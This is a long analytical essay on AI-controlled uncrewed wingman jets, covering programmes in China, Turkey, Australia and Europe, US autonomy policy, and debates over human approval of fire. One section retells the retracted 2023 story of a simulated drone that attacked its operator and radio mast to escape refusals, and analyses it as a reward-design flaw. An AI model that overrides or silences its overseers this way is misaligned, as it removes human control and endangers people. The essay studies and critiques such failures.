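Evidence about China's FH-97A has built up slowly. Its predecessor, the FH-97, appeared as a concept at the Zhuhai air show in 2021. Reuters' *China unveils 'loyal wingman' armed drone concept* noted that it looked nearly identical to the American XQ-58A Valkyrie and that the developer released no technical details. In 2022 the developer showed a model of the FH-97A with a new nose and air intakes on its sides. The aircraft shown at Zhuhai in December 2026 appeared to be full-size. Earlier accounts had found no visual proof of a flight, but UA.News' *China showed the FH-97A drone in Zhuhai, which appears to be full-sized*, citing The War Zone, reports that pictures from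 flight tests have emerged, including a take-off from a runway.

The pictures are good evidence that the FH-97A can fly, but they don't show that an AI agent was choosing its manoeuvres. The aircraft also carried Chinese air force markings, but these don't prove that it has entered service, according to HK01's *FH-97A真機珠海航展首度曝光！*, which again cites The War Zone. HK01 adds that the air intake had moved back to the top of the fuselage, and that such changes often follow wind-tunnel and flight tests.

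The developer claims that, once a human authorises it, the FH-97A can find a target, steer, attack and assess the damage by itself. This could mean that a person authorises the whole mission before the aircraft has found anything. In HK01's account, the drone flies ahead, finds targets and sends the picture back to a pilot, who then gives permission to fire. The human has far more control in HK01's version, but seeing a static aircraft at a show isn't enough to tell which version the developer has built.

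China has shown more of the GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed flying-wing jet. In August 2025 The Aviationist (2025) doubted that it would fly with the J-20 stealth fighter, because mock-ups had appeared at a test site for aircraft carriers. Three months later the Chinese air force released a video of a GJ-11 in formation with a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic warfare jet, though flying in formation doesn't show that the J-20's crew was commanding the GJ-11. TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows* notes that work on a naval version also continues, so the mock-ups may have pointed to a second use for the aircraft.

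Analysts have less evidence about other aircraft. The War Zone's *New Chinese Stealth Tactical Jet Breaks Cover* reports that a picture of a tailless uncrewed jet flying beside a transport aircraft appeared online in July 2025. Chinese state media described the CH-7 stealth reconnaissance drone at Zhuhai in 2026 as a flying prototype. The War Zone could not confirm this, according to UA.News' *CH-7 drone or mock-up to be displayed at airshow in China*. Earlier CH-7s in flight had a yellow protective coating, while the one at the show was grey.

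A light fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions appeared at the same show, but only as a pair of models. Global Times' *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept* quotes an expert who argues that pilots would already know the limits of a wingman that shares their own jet's design. That is a sensible point about trust, but it covers only the airframe, because a pilot who knows how tightly an uncrewed jet can turn still doesn't know when its software will make it turn.

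### Training with wingmen that don't yet exist

Chinese pilots are already practising with uncrewed wingmen, though the public reports mostly describe simulators. Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) draws on Chinese military media accounts of young pilots in an air brigade in southern China fighting several waves of enemies under electronic interference, with help from simulated drones. In another exercise, a pilot flew with computer-generated wingmen against people operating real equipment thousands of kilometres away.

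Simulators let pilots learn how to divide their attention before there are enough aircraft to fly with. But a simulated wingman does whatever its programmers expect the real one to do, so pilots may learn to rely on software that behaves differently in the air.

There is some outside evidence of work beyond simulators. Indian Defense News cites a study by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which says that Chinese units, including a J-20 brigade at Wuhu in eastern China, began testing ways to combine crewed and uncrewed aircraft as early as 2024. The two-seat version of the J-20 would suit the job, because the second crew member could manage the drones. Commenting on China's September 2025 parade, NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes a plan for AI to help that person process information and control several drones at once. It concludes that control of drones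 from crewed aircraft is "becoming a reality". The parade is evidence of the plan and the aircraft, but not of how well the crewed aircraft and drones work together.

Claims about the software are the hardest to check. The state-owned developer of the FH-97A also makes Hongshan, a system that plans and coordinates missions for many drones. Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* reports a plan to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away, "almost instantly". If the signal goes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, it takes about a quarter of a second each way. That is fast enough to order a patrol but too slow to fly a dogfight, so the aircraft would still need its own software for close combat. Global Times also reports that the operation would be completed through simulation, so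 it would test planning and communications more than fighting.

### Missiles fired at real aircraft

Turkey and Australia have stronger public evidence of a working weapon than the United States. In late 2025, Turkey's Kızılelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, each reportedly hit a target aircraft with an air-to-air missile. The U.S. YFQ-44A's first launch, in July 2026, was against a digital target. The U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026) describes the launch as part of a "deliberate, phased test progression".

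A real target tests more of the steps between finding an aircraft and destroying it:

| Step | Digital target | Real target |
|---|---|---|
| Find and track the target | A computer supplies the track | A sensor has to detect and follow an aircraft |
| Pass the track to the missile and release it | Tested | Tested |
| Missile finds the target with its own radar | Not tested, because nothing reflects the signal | Tested, if the missile uses its radar |
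| Missile steers close enough to hit | Tested only against simulated movement | Tested against real movement |
| Choose which aircraft to attack | Not tested | Not tested if people chose the target beforehand |

A hit also gives outsiders something to check, because cameras can record the impact and recovery teams can collect wreckage. With a digital target, testers have to calculate whether the missile would have hit, and the result depends on how they model the missile and the target.

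But a single hit is very little evidence of reliability, and the two hits can't be combined because they came from different aircraft with different software. As with the T-38 intercepts, the difficulty also depends on how the target flew.

Neither hit shows that the jet could choose a target by itself. People normally choose the target before such a test and clear everything else from the area, so the software has nothing to confuse it with. A crewed fighter or radar aircraft may also supply the track, and a person on board may authorise the shot. In that case, the hit shows that the group can share data well enough to use a missile. To test target selection, the organisers would have to add friendly aircraft, civilian traffic and decoys, and count how often the software picked the wrong target.

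Turkey also plans to put AI into a crewed fighter, the new KAAN stealth jet. SlashGear reports that Turkey's national research council is preparing a library of AI software for the jet's avionics, and that the ground-based part of the system is complete. The software is meant to advise and support the pilot, and the missile shot provides no evidence of how well it will work.

### A lost link over Ukraine

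An S-70 Okhotnik, a large uncrewed Russian jet flying as a wingman, came down over Ukraine in October 2024. Russian forces reportedly destroyed it themselves after losing control of it. If so, the jet was lost because the connection between it and the people controlling it failed, and there is no sign that its software made a bad tactical decision.

"Losing control" could still describe several faults. The radio link might have failed through jamming or damage, or the jet might have received its commands correctly while its flight software or control surfaces failed. Each fault would need a different repair. The incident is good evidence that an air force needs a plan for a jet that stops responding to commands correctly, but it provides little evidence about which fault occurred.

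Developers have to decide in advance whether an uncrewed jet that loses its link will circle and wait, fly home or continue its mission. A jet that holds its last heading at 500 knots travels 50 nautical miles in six minutes, which near a front line may take it into enemy hands. An AI agent that can navigate and avoid threats by itself could make such losses rarer. It would also make decisions about the jet's weapons harder, because the aircraft could keep fighting after losing contact with the person who was supposed to approve its shots. Saab's Centaur runs without command data don't settle this question, because a pilot was still on board.

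### Europe changes its plans

Airbus stopped work on its best-known European wingman before it flew. The company presented the Wingman at the Berlin air show in June 2024 as a jet that a Eurofighter pilot would command on dangerous missions, and compared the full-size model on display to a "show car" (Airbus, 2024). In November 2026 Laurent Le Quement, an Airbus marketing manager, told a conference in Munich that the company had dropped the design in favour of another, the U760 Ravenstorm. Some accounts describe this as a pause, since Airbus has reportedly left open a return to the Wingman.

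Le Quement blamed the timetable for the end of Airbus's Wingman, according to Onalert's *Η Airbus βάζει τέλος στην ανάπτυξη του Wingman* (2026). The aircraft would have been ready close to 2040, and customers, above all Germany, wanted something much sooner. Nobody had asked for its supersonic speed, and it needed a purpose-built engine, while the Ravenstorm will use one from a business jet. He added that equipping such an aircraft with an advanced radar for air combat would raise the price considerably. That may explain why many European plans put strike missions first.

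The programmes stood as follows in late 2026:

| Aircraft | What existed | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus Wingman | A full-size model | Stopped or paused |
| U740 Valkyrie (Airbus and Kratos) | A European version that first flew in October 2026 | Ready for combat in 2029 |
| U760 Ravenstorm (Airbus) | A concept | In service in 2032 |
| CA-1 Europa (Helsing and Hensoldt) | In development | First flight in 2027 |

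Le Quement said of the Ravenstorm that "we know it can fly", but he was relying on the Barracuda, a demonstrator that first flew 20 years earlier (Airbus, 2026). The Barracuda supports confidence in the Ravenstorm's shape, but it can't show whether the new aircraft's mission software will work. Aviation Week's *Airbus Unveils Ravenstorm CCA Concept In Berlin* gives 2032 as Airbus's target for having the aircraft ready for delivery.

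The Valkyrie is further ahead because Airbus started from an American aircraft that already flew. In March Airbus (2026) announced that it was preparing two Valkyries for a first flight with a European mission system. Newdick (2026), in *European U740 Variant Of The XQ-58A Valkyrie Has Flown*, reported in October that the aircraft had flown. Airbus doesn't expect to fly it as a team with a Eurofighter until 2027, so it is still untested as a wingman.

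Germany has also changed its plans for buying such jets. UA.News' *Germany abandons direct purchase of MQ-28 Ghost Bat*, citing Breaking Defense, reports that the German defence ministry told Boeing in October 2026 that it would not buy the MQ-28 directly. The ministry gave no reason, so the decision isn't evidence that the aircraft performed badly. Fakti.bg's *Germany changes course for its new unmanned fighter* adds that Boeing and its German partner Rheinmetall can still enter a wider competition, with tests of the rival aircraft expected from 2027. One rival is Helsing's CA-1, which Grosswald reports is planned to fly for the first time that year. It would therefore have little flight experience when the tests began, while the MQ-28 reportedly shot down a target in 2025.

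Germany had wanted its first wingmen in 2029, but Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, expects the competition to last into the next decade. Airbus still gives 2029 for the Valkyrie, though the aircraft could be ready by then without anyone having ordered it.

In June 2026, France and Germany also gave up their joint fighter, one of those the wingmen were supposed to accompany, as Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* reports. German Defence Minister Boris Pistorius blamed the companies, which had argued over leadership and intellectual property. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* reports that Germany plans to choose its next step in the first quarter of 2027. The partners still intend to keep the "combat cloud", the network meant to connect aircraft and drones, according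 to Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse*. For now, European wingmen will have to work with existing jets such as the Eurofighter and F-35.

### Is it a US–China race?

EurAsian Times calls AI a new frontier of competition between China and the United States, and both countries are clearly investing in similar aircraft. Whether either is ahead is much less clear. The public evidence looks like this:

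| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a human, both in real aircraft or controlling them | Against a crewed F-16, September 2023 | Against a remotely controlled drone, by early 2023 |
| Uncrewed jet flies with crewed stealth fighters | December 2020 | Air force video, November 2025 |
| Fighter pilot gives orders to an uncrewed jet | In flight, from October 2025 | In simulators |
| Uncrewed jet fires an air-to-air missile | At a digital target, July 2026 | No launch in the reports above |

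On this evidence, the United States has shown more of the complete system. It has also published more about its tests. China's silence about a test is only weak evidence that the test never took place. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a Chinese pilot has commanded a wingman in flight, and that China would have publicised it 40 per cent of the time. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to

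0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 38 per cent

If a country publicised 90 per cent of such tests, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. American secrecy about the 2023 dogfights causes a similar problem.

Some of the strongest results have also come from countries outside the supposed two-country race. Turkey and Australia reportedly hit real targets before the American jets fired at digital ones, and Sweden's Centaur flights came before the X-62A's infrared intercepts. Reuters was already describing a race in 2021, and it listed Britain, India, Australia and Russia among the countries developing loyal wingmen. No single test ranks these countries, because one may have better aircraft while another has better software or more pilots who know how to use it.

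## 2023 to 2026: The dispute over who decides to fire

In May 2023 Col. Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated test in which an AI drone turned on its operator. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) reported the talk for the host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, and Willison (2023) quotes the key passage. In Hamilton's account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human had the final say on each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it treated the human's refusals as obstacles and "attacked the operator in the simulation".

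The test almost certainly never happened. The Air Force denied it on 1 June, and the next day the Society said Hamilton had retracted his comments, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces the Society's correction, in which Hamilton admits he "mis-spoke" and calls the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He adds that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in a simulator or in the air. Some outlets had already reported it as a real test, including Defence Connect, whose *Skynet goes rogue* said the drone "decided it would be more efficient to remove its human operator".

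Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and an invented example shows when it would be. In it, a drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, but the operator refuses three of the attacks.

| Firing rule | Score if the drone obeys | Score if it silences the operator at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fire unless the operator refuses | 7 | 10 |
| Fire only after the operator approves | 7 | 0 |

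The drone gains by attacking the operator only if silence counts as permission. Penalizing it for killing her would not be enough to fix the reward, because it could also silence her by destroying her radio mast, as it did next in Hamilton's story. The developer made the same kind of mistake as rewarding a dogfighting agent for gun hits without accounting for collisions.

The simulator would also have to include an operator or a mast that the drone could hit, not just a signal carrying the operator's answer. Requiring approval has a weakness too, because an agent that earns points for destroyed sites could learn to make weak evidence look strong. The story is a useful warning about rewards and about what a weapon does when no answer arrives, but it is not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

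### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), the latest published version, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. The 2012 version set the same standard, and an official quoted by the department called the 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change".

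The directive's main dividing line is the choice of target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select "specific target groups" as well as individual targets, and the software may then track the targets, rank them and decide when to fire. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. Applied to an uncrewed wingman, the definitions give these results:

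| Pilot's order | Category |
|---|---|
| Attack this aircraft now | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack those four aircraft once you are in position | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack any fighter of that type in this area | Autonomous |
| Attack any fighter that crosses this line, while I watch and can stop you | Autonomous, with operator supervision |

An order to attack four specific aircraft could lead to four launches over several minutes with no further human decision. A semi-autonomous weapon could therefore fit the Air Force's descriptions of the YFQ-44A's July 2026 missile test as both a human decision and an autonomous firing sequence.

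The directive also permits autonomous weapons, though most of them need approval from senior officials at two points:

1. Before formal development, three officials review the design: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the weapon leaves room for human judgment, keeps its attacks within a set time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
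2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The officials now look for results from realistic tests, including possible enemy countermeasures. They also check the operators' training, the plans for monitoring the weapon and a full legal review.

A modified weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. This could be hard to apply to AI pilots, whose developers may change the software every day. Each update might be too small to require a new review, but fifty of them could produce a very different weapon. The directive doesn't specify how much change counts as substantial.

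Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review if they have no autonomous mode. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend crewed aircraft, bases or uncrewed vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, have an operator supervising them, and engage only "materiel targets". An uncrewed jet that shot down missiles aimed at an F-22 might therefore need no senior review. It is less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter would count as a materiel target. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

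### Criticism of the directive

The phrase "appropriate levels" has drawn the most criticism. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguity of the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association noted that the new text again left the phrase unexplained. Some flexibility may be justified, because a person choosing one aircraft to attack needs different information from a person authorising a defence against twenty missiles, and a single rule would suit one of them badly. But without a definition, it is hard to show that a programme has broken the standard.

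The directive also has limited reach. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it binds only the Department of Defense and not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Outsiders also can't easily check how the department applies it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so.

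In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provided a rare look at how the Pentagon applies its six principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but four officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment.

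Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and KJZZ does not name any of them, so the survey is not evidence about the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen. Its evidence about staffing is more worrying, because a review works only if the people building a weapon know what the reviewers will look for. The group that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

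### An update that is overdue

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text most likely still applies.

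Trump's memorandum does not make clear which way the update will go. Its main purpose is to speed up the military's use of AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that it revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions. But it also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes a White House promise to preserve "clear lines of accountability". The update could radically change US policy, as Mondaq suggests, but so far that is only a prediction.

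*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover both the drone that carries the missile and the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This would matter for wingmen such as the YFQ-44A, whose software received its target track from another source in the July test. If a program on another computer filters the tracks a pilot sees, it narrows her choice of targets, even if the jet attacks only what she selects.

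The policy also affects software suppliers. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, wanted its contract to bar the use of its software in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The directive permits such weapons, so his condition could cover them. Anthropic sued after the administration tried to stop federal agencies from using its software and label it a supply chain risk.

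### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international rules. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to target people. It wants limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering the types of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and whether civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene.

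These rules would not clearly ban an AI fighter. A military jet is an object, but it usually has a person inside, so states could argue about whether attacking one counts as targeting people. Under the proposed limits, an uncrewed jet that could attack fighters for five minutes in a closed combat zone would be much easier to justify than one that patrolled near an airline route all afternoon. The ban on unpredictable weapons could be a bigger obstacle. Wood, the philosopher who compares AI systems to military working dogs, argues that such systems will always be partly unpredictable, so states would have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much.

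The US directive and the Red Cross position both call for limits on time and area, but they differ on who sets them. The directive ties the limits to what commanders and operators intend, and a later administration can rewrite it. A treaty would bind the states that joined it, even in a war they were losing.

Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a non-binding resolution that arranged further talks. The United States and Russia have resisted a new treaty and argue that the law of war already applies.

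### Is air combat too fast for human approval?

The main military argument against human approval is about speed:

1. Air combat moves too fast for a person to approve each shot.
2. An air force that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't.
3. Air forces will not accept losing for this reason.
4. They will therefore stop requiring human approval.

The Pentagon revised the US military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the doctrine's warning that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human starts an action to systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors it. It also says that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official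 told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes the future.

The argument depends heavily on distance. If two jets fly towards each other at a combined 600 metres per second, and a pilot needs six seconds to check a target and approve a shot, the jets will be 3.6 kilometres closer by the time the pilot approves it.

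| Distance apart | Time until the jets meet | Share of that time used by approval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 100 seconds | 6% |
| 20 km | 33 seconds | 18% |
| 10 km | 17 seconds | 36% |
| 2 km | 3.3 seconds | More than all of it |

At long range, human approval might not delay the shot at all. If the jet detects its opponent at 60 kilometres and can fire at 37, the pilot has about 38 seconds to decide before the opponent is in range. The pilot loses that time if the software requests approval only when it is ready to shoot.

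Even a full six-second delay would not necessarily lose the fight. Suppose that both jets fly at 300 metres per second and keep coming, and that both sides' missiles average 1,000 metres per second. The faster side fires at 60 kilometres, and its missile arrives after 60,000 / 1,300 ≈ 46 seconds. The slower side fires six seconds later, when the jets are 56.4 kilometres apart, and its missile arrives at

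6 + 56,400 / 1,300 ≈ 49 seconds

When the slower side's jet is hit, its missile is only three seconds from the other jet. If that missile is already steering by its own radar, both jets are likely to be lost. Firing first is still an advantage, because it may force the opponent to turn away before shooting. But the jets get only 3.6 kilometres closer in six seconds, so a sensor that detects the enemy 4 kilometres farther away would make up for the delay.

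The claim about speed is right in a dogfight, where a gun shot may be available for less than a second and no pilot could approve each one from another aircraft. But the pilot could still choose the opponent beforehand and let the software time the shots, which the directive already allows. An incoming missile leaves even less time, and the directive has an exemption for defence against sudden attacks.

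Large numbers of attackers are a greater problem than speed. If 20 aircraft attack from 60 kilometres, the pilot has only 100 seconds, but approving fire on them one at a time takes 120. If they fly in five groups of four and she approves fire on each group as a whole, she needs about 30 seconds. That works only if she can be confident that every aircraft in a group is hostile.

The argument therefore supports letting software fire in some fights without a person approving each shot, but not letting it choose the targets. It also holds only if the faster side makes no more mistakes than the slower one. Software that fires without waiting for approval may shoot down friendly aircraft that a person would have recognised, and an air force can also lose a battle through such mistakes. KJZZ reports that AI researchers and international organisations also fear such weapons could quickly escalate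 a war.

The prediction could come true even if the reasoning behind it is weak. An air force may drop human approval if it believes its rival has, and it can't easily check whether that is true. A rival could switch from "fire after approval" to "fire unless stopped" with a software update that no satellite would detect. This is a serious difficulty for any treaty, but it is also a reason to want one with inspections or shared test records, because secrecy encourages each side to assume the worst.

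On 30 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to prepare for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command would have reason to favour weapons that need less human attention. The memorandum concerns organisation and spending, and the Law Review's account mentions no change to the rules on firing.

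### Approval in advance and the lost data link

Approval in advance solves much of the problem of speed, but it can go out of date. If a jet loses sight of a target that flies at 0.3 kilometres per second, then after *t* seconds the target could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (0.3 × *t*)² square kilometres

Suppose that the region has one other aircraft for every 10,000 square kilometres.

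| Time since the jet last saw the target | Radius of the circle | Average number of other aircraft inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 km | 0.003 |
| 30 seconds | 9 km | 0.03 |
| 100 seconds | 30 km | 0.28 |

If the jet loses sight of its target for ten times as long, it has a hundred times as many chances to find the wrong aircraft. A time limit on the approval should therefore run from the last good sighting as well as from the pilot's order. An area limit also helps because it can keep the jet away from an airline route. If the jet never loses its target, the approval stays useful for longer, although a ceasefire or an attempt to surrender could still make the shot wrong.

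A harder question is what the jet should do when it loses its data link to the pilot. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the intended time, area and other limits, it must stop or get more input from an operator. A jet that has lost its link can't get more input, so under this rule it would have to stop.

An enemy could exploit that by jamming the link. If jamming blocks 30 per cent of a jet's requests to fire, a jet that needs approval for each shot loses about 30 per cent of its shots. At long range, that is a much greater handicap than a six-second delay. Jamming is therefore a better argument for autonomy than human reaction time, at least for a jet that has to fight far from its pilot. The link may be harder to jam when the pilot flies close by.

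One compromise is for the pilot to select her targets before the jet enters the jammed area and set her approval to expire after a fixed time, such as 90 seconds. The jet could finish the attacks she had chosen but could not pick new targets. If it did pick new ones, it would be an autonomous weapon under the directive, whatever its operator had intended.

The drawback of this compromise is that nobody can call the jet back during those 90 seconds. As in Hamilton's story, silence would count as permission, but only for a limited time and against targets that a person had already chosen. A longer expiry time makes the jet harder to disarm by jamming, but it also raises the chance that the pilot's approval is no longer right when the jet fires. The right length depends on how crowded the sky is and how well the jet tracks its target, so a single figure for all missions would make little sense.

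### Can one pilot answer for several jets?

US policy places responsibility on people. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual interprets that law as imposing duties on people, not weapons. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, argued in 2013 that someone can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does even if no human controls a particular attack, because people still decide how to program it and a commander still decides to use it.

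That is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it helps less in deciding who should be, because the person who gives an order may have had little control over what followed. If a pilot receives requests to fire from four jets within 20 seconds, she has an average of five seconds for each. She formally approves every shot but may do little more than press a button. Even with more time, people accept bad advice, as the participants in CAE's simulator did. Crews also came to rely too heavily on the Patriot air defence system.

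Four invented mistakes show how the responsibility could fall on different people:

| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected a friendly jet after ignoring a clear warning | The pilot |
| She chose the right aircraft, but her wingman lost it in cloud and attacked another | The developers, and the officials who accepted how the jet handles lost tracks |
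| An update the night before made the jet worse at identifying aircraft | The developers, and whoever released the update without enough testing |
| Four jets asked for approval at once, and she approved a bad shot | The commander who gave one pilot four jets |

The pilot made the final decision in at least two of these cases, but she is clearly the main person at fault only in the case of the ignored warning. It would be unfair to punish her for an update she did not know about, but just as wrong to excuse everyone because the fault was in the software.

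Supporters of autonomy can reply that human approval has never guaranteed accountability. In April 1994 two US F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The Air Force court-martialled only one officer, who had been on a radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an honest mistake may not lead to a conviction, whether a pilot or a program identified the target. The state can still owe compensation in either case.

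They can also point out that an uncrewed jet may leave better evidence than a human pilot's memory. It can record what its sensors detected, which software version was running, what the pilot saw on her display and when she gave each order. The directive requires technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. Such records would settle many disputes about who knew what, though they may not show why a neural network classed a friendly aircraft as hostile.

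These replies are strong for a single mistake but weaker for a software fault that many jets share. The people who approve the software therefore carry more responsibility than any one pilot. They are also harder to identify afterwards because they work in several companies and offices. Kendall's view that the people who create, test and use such machines should all answer for them fits this situation better than a rule that always blames the pilot.

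An air force could make this workable by recording before each flight who approved the software, who set the limits on time and area, and who decided how many jets one pilot would lead. It could also cap that number so the pilot has time to consider each group of targets. Otherwise an investigation could easily hold only the pilot responsible, because the pilot's name may be the only one recorded for the shot.
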